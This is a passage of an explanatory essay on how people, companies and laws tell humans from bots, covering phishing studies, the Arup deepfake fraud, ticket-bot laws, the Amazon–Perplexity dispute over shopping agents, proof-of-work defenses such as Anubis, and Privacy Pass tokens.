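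Earlier results give this some support. Jones and Bergen (2023), in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, found that people who had played more rounds of their online game, or knew more about language models, were better at detecting AI. But good players may have been more inclined to keep playing. Participants in Jakesch and colleagues' experiment did not improve with immediate feedback. Short training on artificial speech changed listeners' brain responses but not their accuracy, according to *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*.

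Russell and colleagues also tested their readers only on models from one period and did not retest them a year later. Someone who has learned the words typical of 2024 models may do much worse on a model that uses different ones. The skill may not carry over from one medium to another either, as the title of *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* indicates. For example, an accountant who easily recognizes ChatGPT's prose has probably had no practice detecting a clone of the finance director's voice.

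### Phishing and training

Phishing is fraud by a message that poses as a trusted sender, often to get a password. Until recently, a criminal could send one crude message to everybody or spend time researching each target. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, tested whether software could do the research and the writing. They divided 101 volunteers, mostly recruited around universities, into four groups and counted how many clicked on a link:

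| Email | Clicked |
|---|---|
| Ordinary phishing email | 12% |
| Written by human experts | 54% |
| Researched and written by AI | 54% |
| Written by AI with some human help | 56% |

With only about 25 people in each group, the true click rate for the AI emails could be roughly 35% to 71%. The experiment therefore shows that the AI and expert emails both did much better than the ordinary email, but not that they were equally good. The volunteers had also agreed to receive targeted marketing emails, which may have made them more willing to click. The experts wrote one email for their whole group, while the AI tool wrote a separate one for each person.

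The last difference favors the AI tool in the comparison, but it is also why criminals would want one. Researching each target individually used to be too expensive in most cases. Heiding and colleagues estimate that automation can make phishing up to 50 times more profitable when the audience is large. Checking the spelling doesn't protect anyone against such messages.

Employers have responded by training their staff. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues followed more than 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health, a hospital system, for eight months in 2023. About once a month, each employee received a fake phishing email. Those who clicked the link saw one of four kinds of training page or, in the control group, an ordinary error message. The researchers assigned employees to groups at random, so a difference between the groups could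 be attributed to the training.

Training lowered the average failure rate by only 2%. The wording of the email mattered far more, since some emails fooled 1% or 2% of recipients and others more than 30%. Employees who had recently taken the compulsory annual security course did no better than those who had taken it long before.

One reason is that few people got much training. In a typical month only about 10% clicked, so the other 90% saw no training page. More than half of the visits to the page ended within ten seconds. Employees who completed an interactive lesson were 19% less likely to click on a later email, but people who finish such lessons may be more careful to begin with. (Those who completed more of the static lessons actually did worse.)

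Over the whole period, more than 56% of employees clicked at least once. If everyone had the same 10% chance of clicking on each of eight emails, about 57% would click at least once. The comparison is rough because the real emails varied in difficulty, but it suggests that the problem isn't confined to a few gullible people whom an employer could identify and train. Ho and colleagues found that avoiding one email was a poor predictor of avoiding the next.

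An earlier trial with 14,000 employees of another organization found no benefit from this kind of training, and some sign of harm. Better lessons that people actually finish might work. But a criminal may need only one employee to click, and at a company with 1,000 employees, cutting the click rate from 10% to 8% would still leave 80 who do.

### Checking through a second channel

In January 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong finance department of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message about a "confidential transaction" that appeared to come from the company's chief financial officer in the UK. The University of Hong Kong's *Engineering giant Arup falls victim to deepfake scam* (2024) reports that the employee suspected phishing, but dropped those doubts after joining a video call where the chief financial officer and several colleagues looked and sounded as they should.

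Everyone else on the call was fake. Police told Hong Kong Free Press (2024) and other media that the criminals had made the impersonations from video and audio on YouTube. The employee sent HK$200 million, which Fortune (2024) puts at $25.6 million, in 15 transfers to five bank accounts. Business Insider reports that the employee discovered the fraud about a week later, after contacting headquarters.

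The employee was right to suspect the message, but paid after seeing what looked like the chief financial officer on a video call. The criminals had arranged that call too, so it wasn't an independent check. A second channel is useful only if the person checking chooses it, for example by calling the chief financial officer on the number in the company's directory. Even a perfect imitation of someone's face doesn't let a criminal answer that person's phone. HRD's *Firm targeted by HK$200-million deepfake incident in Hong Kong revealed* reports Arup's statement that the criminals had not compromised any of its internal systems, so such a call would presumably have reached the real chief financial officer.

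After the Arup fraud, a police officer advised the public to be "vigilant even in meetings with lots of participants". That advice still relies on people to judge by appearances, which they do poorly, and to decide when to be suspicious. A company can instead require a call back for every payment above a certain amount, however genuine the request seems. Employees then don't have to suspect their boss of being a fake, and a criminal gains little by calling the transaction confidential. The transfers at Arup averaged over HK$13 million, so even a check after the first one would have saved more than 90% of the money.

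Calling back delays honest requests by a few minutes. It can also fail if criminals have taken over the phone number or if the person who confirms the payment has been deceived too. And it works only between people who already have a reliable way to reach each other. A family can agree to hang up and call back on a known number, but someone dealing with a new supplier or a stranger from a dating site has no such number. For those cases, Lyu expects protection to come from cryptographically signed media and forensic software, because "simply looking harder at pixels will no longer be adequate."

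## Ticket and shopping bots: from technical tests to legal bans

Websites that sell concert tickets can't impose security procedures on their customers the way a company can require its staff to call back before every large payment. For years, sellers such as Ticketmaster relied on CAPTCHAs instead. When these failed, governments made it illegal to bypass them.

CAPTCHAs were never likely to protect tickets for long, because tickets are worth far more than free email accounts. Fortune (2016) reports that resellers in New York charged 49% above face value on average. On a $100 ticket, that markup is $49, about 49,000 times the tenth of a cent that a solving service might charge per CAPTCHA.

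### Wiseguy Tickets

In March 2010, US prosecutors announced charges against four men behind Wiseguy Tickets, a company that bought tickets in bulk for brokers. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Indicted in $25 Million Scheme Defrauding and Hacking Ticketmaster* (2010), the company had bought more than 1.5 million tickets and made over $25 million, or about $17 per ticket.

The ticket sellers allowed only people, not programs, to buy tickets, and they limited each customer to a few. CAPTCHAs directly enforced the first rule and helped with the second, since a broker with a hundred false names would still need somebody to read and type a hundred distorted words. The sellers also blocked suspicious network addresses and made buyers' computers solve math problems, which slowed down anyone buying many blocks of tickets at once.

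Wiseguy's software posed as thousands of separate visitors and answered the CAPTCHAs in a fraction of a second, partly with optical character recognition. It made occasional mistakes, as a person would. Fans needed several seconds to read and type the letters, so the test delayed the people it was supposed to help. For one Bruce Springsteen concert in July 2008, Wiseguy got nearly half of the 440 floor tickets on public sale.

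The prosecutors had two legal theories. The first was wire fraud. They argued that Wiseguy had lied about who was buying, and so had deprived the sellers of their right to choose their customers and of the goodwill they earned by selling to the public. The second relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking, which forbids access to a computer without authorization.

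The defendants replied that they had at most broken Ticketmaster's terms of use, for which it could sue them. A CAPTCHA would have let human visitors through, and Lincoln Daily News quotes their lawyer, Mark Rush, asking whether anyone would be in court if the defendants had hired 100,000 people to visit the site at the same time.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, also warned the court against treating a breach of a website's terms as a crime, because hardly anyone reads those terms. In October 2010, Judge Katharine Hayden refused to dismiss the case. She noted that prosecutors in an earlier case had relied only on a breach of terms, whereas Wiseguy had allegedly also defeated barriers in the website's code. According to EFF, she wanted to hear the evidence at trial before deciding whether that difference made the conduct criminal.

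Three of the men pleaded guilty that November and later received probation, while the fourth was still abroad. Because the case never went to trial, it left open whether beating a CAPTCHA was a federal crime in itself.

### What New York found

New York banned ticket bots in 2010, but according to Mondaq, the law provided only civil remedies, and brokers kept using the bots. The state's attorney general, Eric Schneiderman, investigated for three years and published the report *Obstructed View* in January 2016.

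One broker bought 1,012 tickets to a U2 concert in a single minute. The ABA Journal's *New York AG says ticket sales for concerts, sporting events* adds that the limit was four per customer, so the broker must have made at least 253 seemingly separate purchases. Finger Lakes Public Radio (2016) reports that another bot bought 520 Beyoncé tickets in three minutes. It also reports that one unlicensed vendor made a $16 million profit in 2013 by selling nearly $31 million worth of tickets on the resale site StubHub.

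In his *Prepared Statement for the Record*, Schneiderman (2016) told a Senate subcommittee why New York's law hadn't deterred these brokers. The state first had to detect the bots, which were good at imitating people. Brokers who were caught could pay the penalty out of their profits, including those from states where bots were still legal. The buyer of the Beyoncé tickets paid a penalty of $600,000. Another bot user had written that only the risk of criminal charges would make him stop.

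The settlements got larger. The Madison County Courier's *Says vendors illegally purchased and resold hundreds of thousands of tickets* lists payments by six brokers, ranging from $55,000 to the $3.35 million paid by Prestige Entertainment, which bought the U2 tickets.

Bots were only part of the reason fans couldn't get tickets. On average, about 46% of tickets went on sale to the general public, according to Fortune's *What New York's Attorney General Thinks About Ticket Bots* (2016). Insiders, special groups and holders of certain credit cards got the rest. Schneiderman, the attorney general, found that the public sale for two Justin Bieber concerts in an 18,000-seat arena had included only 2,000 seats, so most fans would have missed out even without bots.

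### The BOTS Act

In December 2016, the U.S. Congress passed the Better Online Ticket Sales (BOTS) Act. It forbids circumventing a "security measure, access control system, or other technological control" that a ticket seller uses to enforce its posted purchase limits or its rules on the order of purchase. The law covers public events at venues that hold more than 200 people.

To win a case against a buyer, the government has to show that the seller had posted a purchasing limit or rule, that a technical measure enforced it, and that the buyer got around the measure. A CAPTCHA that any cheap program can solve has the same legal protection as one that no program can solve, so the government can still win a case after the CAPTCHA has stopped keeping bots out.

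The Act also forbids selling tickets obtained this way if the reseller took part in the violation, could control it, or "knew or should have known" about it. Schneiderman had asked for a similar rule in New York, because resellers could otherwise pay someone else to run the bot and claim ignorance.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, enforces the Act, and state attorneys general can sue on behalf of their residents. Fans can't sue under it, as Kelley Drye's *Better Online Ticket Sales Act of 2016* points out. The Act makes an exception for security researchers, who would otherwise break the law by testing a seller's defenses. Congress did not follow Schneiderman's advice to add criminal penalties.

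Despite the Act's name, its ban does not mention bots. The FTC describes it as a law against "computer software like bots", but someone who evades a purchase limit by hand may also be circumventing a technological control. Using Mark Rush's 100,000 hired people might therefore be illegal now, depending on how they got past the limit.

### Five cases in nine years

The FTC brought its first cases under the Act in January 2021, more than four years after it became law. It accused three New York brokers of using bots and false accounts to buy over 150,000 tickets. The settlements imposed more than $31 million in penalties, but the brokers paid only about $3.7 million because the FTC accepted that they couldn't afford the rest.

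That is 12% of the headline figure, or about $25 per ticket. It may have taken most of the profit on those tickets, if the brokers made about as much as Wiseguy's $17 on each. But a broker who thinks the FTC catches one offender in ten would expect the penalty to cost only $2.50 per ticket, and with only three cases in four years, one in ten may be too high. Concert Specials, one of the three brokers, had also settled with New York for $480,000.

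The FTC brought its next case in August 2025, against Key Investment Group, a broker in Maryland. It alleged that the company and its affiliates had bought nearly 380,000 tickets in about 14 months, including 2,280 to Taylor Swift concerts, which brought a profit of about $1.2 million, or over $500 per ticket. For one of the concerts, the company allegedly used 49 accounts to buy 273 tickets when the limit was six. The average was 5.6 tickets per account, so most or all of the accounts could have stayed within the limit.

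Key Investment Group disputes the charges and argues that the BOTS Act covers only automated buying. The Act's wording seems to favor the FTC on this point, though it isn't clear that Congress meant circumventing a security measure to include opening a second account by hand.

Ticketmaster apparently knew about the accounts. PPC Land reports that an internal presentation from September 2018 attributed more than 3,100 fake accounts to the broker. In September 2025, the FTC and seven states sued Ticketmaster and its parent company, Live Nation. They alleged that Ticketmaster had let brokers exceed its ticket limits and then helped them resell the tickets on its resale service, where it collected a second set of fees. Five brokers allegedly held some 246,000 tickets in more than 6,300 accounts. Live Nation also disputes the claims, and both complaints contain allegations rather than court findings.

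The FTC based its BOTS Act claim against Live Nation on the law's resale provision. Congress wrote the Act to protect ticket sellers' defenses, but the FTC used it against a seller that, in the agency's view, didn't want those defenses to work.

### Britain and the European Union

Other governments drew the line in different places:

| Rule | What it forbids | Sanction |
|---|---|---|
| US BOTS Act, 2016 | Getting around a technical measure that enforces a ticket limit or purchase rule, or reselling the tickets when one knew or should have known | Civil penalties, injunctions and damages |
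| UK regulations, July 2018 | Using software to buy more tickets than the limit allows, for financial gain | Criminal conviction and, in England and Wales, an unlimited fine |
| EU rule, from May 2022 | Reselling event tickets to consumers after using automated means to get around a limit or other purchase rule | Penalties that each member state sets |

The UK rule makes using bots a crime, as Schneiderman wanted, but prosecutors have to prove a profit motive and the use of software, so it would seem not to cover a broker who employs twenty people to buy tickets by hand. The EU rule concerns resale, which is easier to detect than the original purchase because resellers have to advertise. But it covers only traders who used automated means to acquire the tickets themselves, so it may not apply to a reseller who buys from someone else's bot. The phrase "should have known" in the American law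 was meant to close that gap.

The heaviest punishment in Britain came under an older law, against fraud. In February 2020, a court in Leeds sentenced two resellers to four years and two and a half years in prison. They had used bots and false identities, and their conduct began long before the 2018 regulations. Wire fraud had also been the most serious charge against Wiseguy, and that charge doesn't depend on the capabilities of anyone's software.

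### Is a ban better than a test?

Unlike a CAPTCHA, a ban doesn't depend on bots being worse than people at some task. A court can also take the profits from years of earlier sales, while a website that detects a bot can only refuse the current one. Resellers also have to operate in public to find customers, usually on one of a few large resale sites.

Still, someone has to detect the bots to enforce a ban, and this gets harder as bots get better at imitating people. The seller has most of the evidence, such as which accounts share a payment card, but may have little reason to look for it. The seller still makes a sale when a broker buys a ticket, and if it also runs a resale site, it can earn a second fee on that ticket. Schneiderman had already complained in 2016 that ticket agents announced limits without consistently enforcing them.

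Legal bans are also harder to enforce against bot operators abroad, whereas a technical test applies to every visitor to the website, wherever they are. Wiseguy's programmers were in Bulgaria, and today a similar company could easily run its whole business from a country that has no law against ticket bots and won't cooperate with the FTC.

A ban works best against large resellers with a business and assets in the country, who also do the most damage. It is much less effective against many small operators or a large one abroad. The FTC has brought only five cases under the BOTS Act in almost nine years, which is too few to show how well the law could work with regular enforcement. Nor do those cases show that it has deterred many brokers.

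### The Taylor Swift sale of November 2022

Ticketmaster had tried a third approach, checking buyers before the sale. Fans who wanted tickets for Taylor Swift's Eras Tour had to register in its Verified Fan program, and about 3.5 million did. Ticketmaster sent access codes to around 1.5 million of them and put the rest on a waiting list.

On November 15, Ticketmaster's website received 3.5 billion requests, about four times its previous peak, from bots and from fans with and without codes. Many people with valid codes waited for hours or got error messages. Ticketmaster sold more than two million tickets that day, then canceled the general sale because it had too few left.

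Joe Berchtold, Live Nation's president, told the Senate in January 2023 that bots had also attacked the servers that checked the access codes. He said the bots failed to get any tickets, but the company had to slow down and even pause the sale. If that is right, the codes kept bots from buying tickets, but the traffic they created still disrupted the sale for everyone else.

Ticketmaster also said soon after the sale that less than 5% of the tickets had appeared on resale sites, compared with 20% to 30% at sales without registration. The company reported this figure four months before the first concert, when brokers still had plenty of time to list their tickets. Key Investment Group's alleged 2,280 tickets are about a tenth of a percent of the two million, which is consistent with a low resale rate. But they suggest that an established broker with many accounts could get through registration.

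No check on buyers could have met most of the demand. Ticketmaster says buyers at such sales take about three tickets each. At that rate, the 3.5 million registered fans would have needed 10.5 million tickets if all of them had been genuine.

### Shoes and consoles

The same kind of software buys limited-edition sneakers and, during the shortage that began in 2020, bought PlayStation 5 consoles. Walmart said that it had blocked more than 20 million bot attempts in the first half hour of one console sale that November. (These are attempts, and a single bot can make thousands.)

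Members of Congress proposed the Stopping Grinch Bots Act in 2018 and later reintroduced it. It would have extended the BOTS Act's approach from tickets to products in online shops, but it did not pass. Using a bot to buy shoes therefore doesn't violate the BOTS Act, though a buyer may still break the shop's terms or commit fraud.

The case for a ban is somewhat weaker here. A stadium has a fixed number of seats, but a manufacturer can usually make more consoles, and the profit from reselling them largely disappeared once Sony had caught up with demand. Sneaker companies could also make more shoes, but they keep some editions scarce on purpose, and bot operators profit from that shortage.

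### Making speed worthless

In an ordinary sale, a bot's main advantage over a person is speed. Sellers can remove this advantage by holding a lottery. Fans enter at any time over a day or two, and the seller draws the winners at random, so entering earlier doesn't improve the chance of winning.

A bot can still enter many times. If there are R real entries and F fake ones, and the seller can't tell them apart, the fake ones win on average a share of

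F / (R + F)

If 100,000 real fans entered a ticket lottery, a broker with 3,100 accounts would win about 3% of the tickets. That is far better for fans than losing half of the best seats, as happened at the Springsteen concert. But a broker with 100,000 accounts would win half of the tickets. In a lottery, the number of identities matters instead of speed, so it works only if false identities are hard to get.

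Sellers can make it harder for resellers to use extra accounts by requiring each account to have a history. When Valve, a games company, took the first reservations for its Steam Deck handheld console in 2021, it restricted them to customers who had bought something from its store before the announcement. A reseller couldn't create such accounts after hearing about the sale. The rule inevitably produced some false positives, because it also kept genuine new customers from ordering at first.

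With named tickets, the seller prints the buyer's name or photograph on the ticket and staff check it at the entrance. Britain's Glastonbury festival has long required buyers to register with a photograph. Bots can't buy these tickets for resale, because only the named people can use them. The system also hurts honest buyers who get sick, or who want to give a ticket as a present, unless the organizer offers a refund or an official resale. Checking names also takes time and staff. New York restricted nontransferable paperless tickets, and *Obstructed View* recommended lifting that restriction.

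A cap on resale prices removes the profit from reselling tickets. In the formula for when an attack is profitable, p × v > c, a CAPTCHA is meant to reduce p, the success rate, while a cap reduces v, the value of each success. If a broker can't legally resell a $100 ticket for more than $100, they can't legally make a profit even if their bot passes the test every time. Ireland banned the resale of tickets above the original price for many events in 2021, and the UK government announced plans for a similar ban in November 2025.

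People can still sell privately for cash, so a cap needs enforcement too. But regulators only have to look at the prices on resale sites, and don't have to prove how a seller got the tickets. This makes a price cap considerably easier to enforce than a ban on bots. (It also stops an ordinary fan from making a profit, which some people would regard as unfair and others as the whole idea.)

Sellers can also charge more in the first place. A reseller can get $149 for a $100 ticket because some fans will pay more than the original price. If the artist charges $149, resellers have little reason to use bots, but fans who only have $100 can't go.

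### Agents that shop for a customer

Ticket laws are based on the assumption that automated buying hurts other customers. An AI agent that orders a kettle for one person, with that person's account and money, takes nothing away from anyone else, but a test that admits only humans would still block it.

The leading case is between Amazon and Perplexity, an AI company whose Comet browser can log in to a customer's Amazon account and place orders. Amazon demanded in November 2025 that Perplexity stop this. According to Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot*, Amazon said that Perplexity had earlier agreed to a pause and then disguised its agent as an ordinary Chrome browser.

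Amazon sued Perplexity under the CFAA, the same law that prosecutors had used against Wiseguy. To win on that claim, Amazon has to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed its computers without authorization, obtained information, and caused losses of at least $5,000 within a year. In March 2026, a federal judge in California found strong evidence for this and temporarily barred Perplexity's agent from Amazon's store.

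On August 4, the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals lifted the ban. The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools* calls this the first ruling by a federal appeals court on whether agents acting for users can legally access online platforms. The judges reasoned that the customers, who direct the agent, "accessed" Amazon, and Perplexity did not. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) quotes their view that a ban "would impair consumer choice", and reports that the court left the ruling in place in September.

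Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that Amazon then filed an amended complaint relying more on contract law, and blocked Meta's assistant, Muse, with a message that unauthorized agents violate the store's conditions of use. Wiseguy's lawyers had argued in 2010 that such disputes belonged under contract law.

Amazon reasonably objects that Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing and appears to store customers' login details. Meta says that Muse can't see passwords. If a shop can't recognize an agent, it can't easily tell an honest one from a thief with a stolen password. But Amazon also has a commercial interest, since it earns money from advertisements that an agent doesn't look at. It also complains that agents bypass its personalized shopping pages, though customers may prefer to skip them.

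In the latest ruling, on December 1, 2026, the judge dismissed parts of the amended suit but let Amazon continue with its claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). At a hearing eleven days earlier, the judge had indicated that a claim about the actions of Perplexity's own employees might also be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). Amazon still has to prove any claims that go ahead.

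The appeals court's reasoning depends heavily on who is using the website. If a program runs on the customer's own computer and follows the customer's instructions, the customer is the visitor. If the servers of the company behind the agent do the browsing, it is easier to argue that the visitor is the company. Two agents could then buy the same kettle for the same person, one legally and the other illegally, without the person or the shop noticing a difference. Technical standards that let agents identify themselves would help the shop recognize them, but would not settle whether it must let them in.

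If a fan tells an AI agent to buy two seats when the limit is four, and the agent solves a CAPTCHA that the seller uses to enforce its posted rules, the purchase may well violate the BOTS Act as written. Congress did not have this kind of purchase in mind when it passed the act in 2016.

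## Tokens, attestation and identity in place of tests

A CAPTCHA can't help Amazon distinguish an honest shopping agent from a thief with a stolen password, because both are programs. Amazon needs to know who runs the program and who is responsible if something goes wrong. Engineers have built several defenses that address questions like these instead of testing what a visitor can do. Some make visitors use up a resource, such as money or computing time, with every request. Others rely on a trusted party to vouch for the visitor, or have a program sign its requests so that the website's operator knows whom to block.

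### A price in computing time

In *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail*, Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor (1992) proposed requiring a sender's computer to solve a small puzzle for each message. The puzzle must be moderately hard to solve but easy to check. In their example, solving takes ten seconds and checking takes a hundredth of a second. Solving a thousand puzzles must also take about a thousand times as long as solving one. Each puzzle depends on the message, the time and the recipient, so a sender can't reuse a solution.

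This method is now called proof of work. Its best-known version for email is Hashcash, which Adam Back invented independently. It uses a hash function, which turns any text into a string of bits that looks random. The sender's computer takes the recipient's address and the date, appends a number, and keeps changing that number until the hash begins with enough zeros. Each extra zero doubles the average number of tries, so twenty zeros take about a million (2²⁰). The recipient can check the result by computing a single hash.

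A spammer's computer can solve the puzzle as well as anyone else's, so the defense doesn't depend on a capability gap. If each email takes ten seconds of computing, someone who writes 20 a day will hardly be affected, but a spammer's computer could send only 8,640 a day. To spare mail that people want, Dwork and Naor also let recipients exempt their regular correspondents and let bulk senders pay a trusted agent to solve the puzzles, using a secret shortcut that the senders never see.

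Laurie and Clayton (2004), in *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work*, calculated how hard the puzzles would have to be. A spammer's computer cost about $1 a day to run, and the spammer might want another $1 in profit. Spammers were charging advertisers around 0.005 cents per message, but had once charged as much as 0.1 cents, and Laurie and Clayton thought that price could return. At 0.1 cents, 2,000 messages a day would bring in the $2. Each puzzle would have to take at least 43 seconds to hold a computer to that number. They estimated that the average computer sent about 60 legitimate messages a day, not counting mailing lists.

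A limit of 2,000 is 33 times what the average computer sent. But spammers would buy faster machines than the ones most people already had. Even with puzzles designed to narrow this difference, a fast machine might be four times quicker than a slow one, so an honest sender with a slow machine could send only about eight times the average.

Spammers could also make other people's computers do the work. If they controlled a million of them, reducing spam to 1% of the volume of legitimate email would mean limiting each machine to 250 messages a day, about four times the average, or one every 346 seconds.

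Puzzles hard enough to deter spammers would also have hindered many legitimate senders, because many people send far more email than average. Laurie and Clayton examined a day's records for about 50,000 customers of a British internet provider. They found that a daily limit of four times the average would have stopped 1.56% of customers, and a limit of eight times the average would have stopped 0.62%. Measured hourly, the puzzles would have inconvenienced 5% to 13% of customers, because people often switch on a computer shortly before they send their mail, whereas a spammer's machine can work all night.

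Back objected that the calculation ignored schemes that require proof of work only for a first contact between strangers. Laurie conceded in a 2004 mailing-list reply, *3. Proof-of-work analysis*, that this might change the numbers, but said it also added many complications. Gardner-Stephen, in *Escalating The War On SPAM Through Practical PoW Exchange*, later proposed requiring proof of work only for messages that a spam filter flags as suspicious. This would spare most honest senders, but the defense would depend on the filter's accuracy. Email providers never made such puzzles a general requirement.

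### Anubis and the AI scrapers

Proof of work came back in 2025 because of scrapers, bots that copy web pages in bulk, often to collect training data for AI models. In a survey of libraries, museums and archives from that year, *Are AI Bots Knocking Cultural Heritage Offline*, 39 of 43 institutions had seen a recent increase in traffic, and 27 of those attributed it to bots collecting AI training data. (Institutions with this problem were probably more likely to answer.)

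According to Rijo, the programmer Xe Iaso released Anubis in January 2025, and the software projects GNOME and FFmpeg adopted it. Anubis requires a visitor's browser to find a hash with a set number of leading zeros before a page opens. Feedbagel's *Website Implements Anubis Proof-of-Work System to Block AI Scraping* reproduces the notice shown to visitors, which says that the scheme is modeled on Hashcash and that the extra work is negligible for one person but adds up for a mass scraper.

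Anubis worked very well at first. Slashdot relayed a report from a GNOME administrator that only about 3.2% of requests got through. In a discussion of *Traffic management and bot protection for the OAPEN Library and DOAB*, the operators of two Finnish publishing services reported 60% to 70% less traffic and no complaints from real visitors, though people who gave up may not have complained.

Most scrapers failed because they couldn't run the puzzle at all, and the computation it required probably had little to do with this. Duke University Libraries explains on its page about the *impact of bots* that Anubis makes a visitor's computer run a little JavaScript, the programming language of web pages, which bots tend not to do. Archiveteam's *Anubis* gives the same explanation. Anubis therefore relied on a capability gap after all, which a scraper's owner could close by using an ordinary browser.

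Briefly's *Codeberg beset by AI bots that now bypass Anubis defense* reports that by August 2025, Codeberg, a Berlin site that hosts software projects, was struggling with crawlers that could now solve its Anubis puzzles. Ryabitsev-Prime, an administrator of kernel.org, which hosts the Linux source code, wrote that bots were solving Anubis at difficulty 5. Kernel.org was receiving about 40,000 requests a minute. Anubis, together with some analysis of the requests, still removed about 45% of them.

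Difficulty 5 means about a million tries, the same as a Hashcash puzzle with twenty zeros. Suppose a rented processor makes ten million tries a second and costs 5 cents an hour. A scraper that solved a new puzzle for every one of kernel.org's 40,000 requests a minute would then pay about $80 a day. The actual cost would be much lower, because a browser that solves one puzzle can normally browse for some time before it needs to solve another. An old phone that makes 100,000 tries a second would take ten seconds to solve the same puzzle. Fudzilla complained of waits of around two minutes to open a GNOME page on a phone. Raising the difficulty would cost the scraper a few more dollars and make the phone unusable for browsing, the same problem Laurie and Clayton had found with email.

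### How Privacy Pass works

With Privacy Pass, a visitor passes a check once and receives tokens to show to websites later, without revealing who they are. *The Privacy Pass Architecture* (Davidson, Iyengar and Wood, 2024) describes four roles. The client is the visitor's browser or phone, and the origin is the website. The attester checks, for example, whether the visitor has solved a CAPTCHA or has a genuine, unlocked device. The issuer signs tokens for visitors the attester has approved.

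A typical visit goes like this:

1. The browser requests a page, and the website replies with a challenge that names an issuer it trusts.
2. If the browser has a suitable token saved, it skips to step 6. Otherwise, it goes to the attester, which carries out its check.
3. The browser creates a random message and blinds it, which means disguising it with another random number. It sends the blinded message to the issuer, usually through the attester.
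4. The issuer signs the blinded message without being able to read it.
5. The browser removes the blinding, which leaves a valid signature on the original message. The message and the signature together are the token.
6. The browser redeems the token by sending it to the website. The website checks the signature and makes sure that nobody has already used the token.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, published this system in June 2024 as RFCs 9576 to 9578. The three documents cover the overall design, the exchange between browser and website, and the issuing of tokens. One of the two kinds of token uses RSA blind signatures.

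Suppose the issuer publishes n = 33 and e = 3, and keeps d = 7 secret. All results are remainders after division by 33, written "mod 33". The issuer signs a message by raising it to the 7th power, and anyone can check the signature by cubing it, which should give back the message. The browser wants a signature on the message 4 and picks 2 as its blinding factor.

- **Blinding:** The browser calculates 4 × 2³ = 32 and sends 32 to the issuer.
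- **Signing:** The issuer calculates 32⁷ mod 33 = 32 and sends back 32. (It is a coincidence of these small numbers that the result is the same.)
- **Unblinding:** The browser divides by 2. In this arithmetic, that means multiplying by 17, because 2 × 17 = 34, which leaves a remainder of 1. Then 32 × 17 = 544, which leaves 16.
- **Checking:** The website calculates 16³ = 4,096, which leaves 4, so 16 is a valid signature on the message 4.

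This works because signing turns the factor 2³ into 2²¹, which leaves a remainder of 2, so dividing by 2 removes the factor. The result is 16, the same as if the issuer had signed 4 directly.

The issuer saw only 32, and the website sees only 4 and 16. Even if they compare their records, they can't link this token to that request. A browser with the message 5 and the blinding factor 7 would also have sent 32, since 5 × 7³ = 1,715, which leaves a remainder of 32 when divided by 33. Every other message the browser could have used also has a blinding factor that gives 32, so even unlimited computing power would not reveal which message it was.

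Anyone who factors 33 into 3 × 11 can work out the secret 7 and forge tokens. Real keys have 2,048 bits, and nobody knows how to factor numbers of that size in a reasonable time. If someone eventually learned how, they could forge new tokens but still couldn't use the numbers to trace old ones.

### What a token hides

The website learns that the visitor passed a check that the issuer accepts, but not who they are or whether two tokens came from the same person. The issuer doesn't learn where anyone used a token. The attester may know who the visitor is, but shouldn't learn which website they are visiting.

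These protections can fail even when the cryptography works. If an issuer signs one token at 3:02 a.m. and a website receives one a second later, the two companies can guess that it is the same token. A network address can also identify a visitor, and Davidson and colleagues note that some arrangements need a service such as Tor to hide it. A dishonest website could get a visitor to use an issuer key that nobody else has, which would link every token made with it to that visitor.

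A token is also only as reliable as the check behind it. Privacy Pass was originally meant to limit abusive traffic from services such as Tor, whose honest users often get risk scores similar to those of bots. Tokens let these users solve one CAPTCHA instead of many, but a bot that can solve the CAPTCHA gets the same tokens. Davidson and colleagues list this use of tokens as a "low-quality, anti-fraud signal", which seems accurate.

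### Apple, Cloudflare and the proposal that Google dropped

In 2022 Apple built Privacy Pass into iOS 16 and macOS Ventura under the name Private Access Tokens. The tokens rely on attestation, a signed statement by a trusted party about a user, device or program. Apple checks that the device is genuine and its Apple account is in good standing, and limits how many tokens the device can get. Another company, such as Cloudflare or Fastly, issues the tokens. A visitor with an iPhone can then enter a website without solving a puzzle or revealing which iPhone they are using. However, a genuine iPhone may still be running a program that taps the screen automatically.

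Cloudflare launched Turnstile in September 2022 as a free replacement for CAPTCHAs, and it can use these tokens. For visitors without them, it runs checks in the background, including small proof-of-work puzzles and tests of whether the browser behaves normally. According to Rijo, Cloudflare reported that the switch cut its own use of challenges by 91% and the average time in a challenge from 32 seconds to about one second. These are good results for visitors, but they don't measure how many bots got through. Turnstile's background checks depend on bots being unable to imitate a normal browser, so only part of the system has moved away from testing.

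In 2023 Google engineers proposed Web Environment Integrity, which would have brought attestation to browsers generally. A website could have asked the browser for a signed statement from an attester, such as the maker of the operating system, that the visitor's device and software were genuine. The engineers argued that this would help websites detect bots and fake accounts without tracking people.

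The Electronic Frontier Foundation, Mozilla, and the makers of the Brave and Vivaldi browsers opposed the plan. They feared that websites would use it to turn away people with an unusual browser or a modified operating system, and eventually those with an ad blocker. The engineers replied that they didn't want to interfere with browser extensions. They also considered withholding the statement at random from a small share of visitors, so that no website could require it. But a website that admitted people without a statement would also have to admit bots without one, so this safeguard would have removed much of the protection.

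In November 2023 Google abandoned the proposal and said it would work on a narrower version for web pages inside Android apps. Apple had introduced something similar a year earlier with far less protest. Google's proposal probably met more resistance because Chrome had well over half of all browser users, whereas few websites could restrict access to Apple users.

### One credential per person

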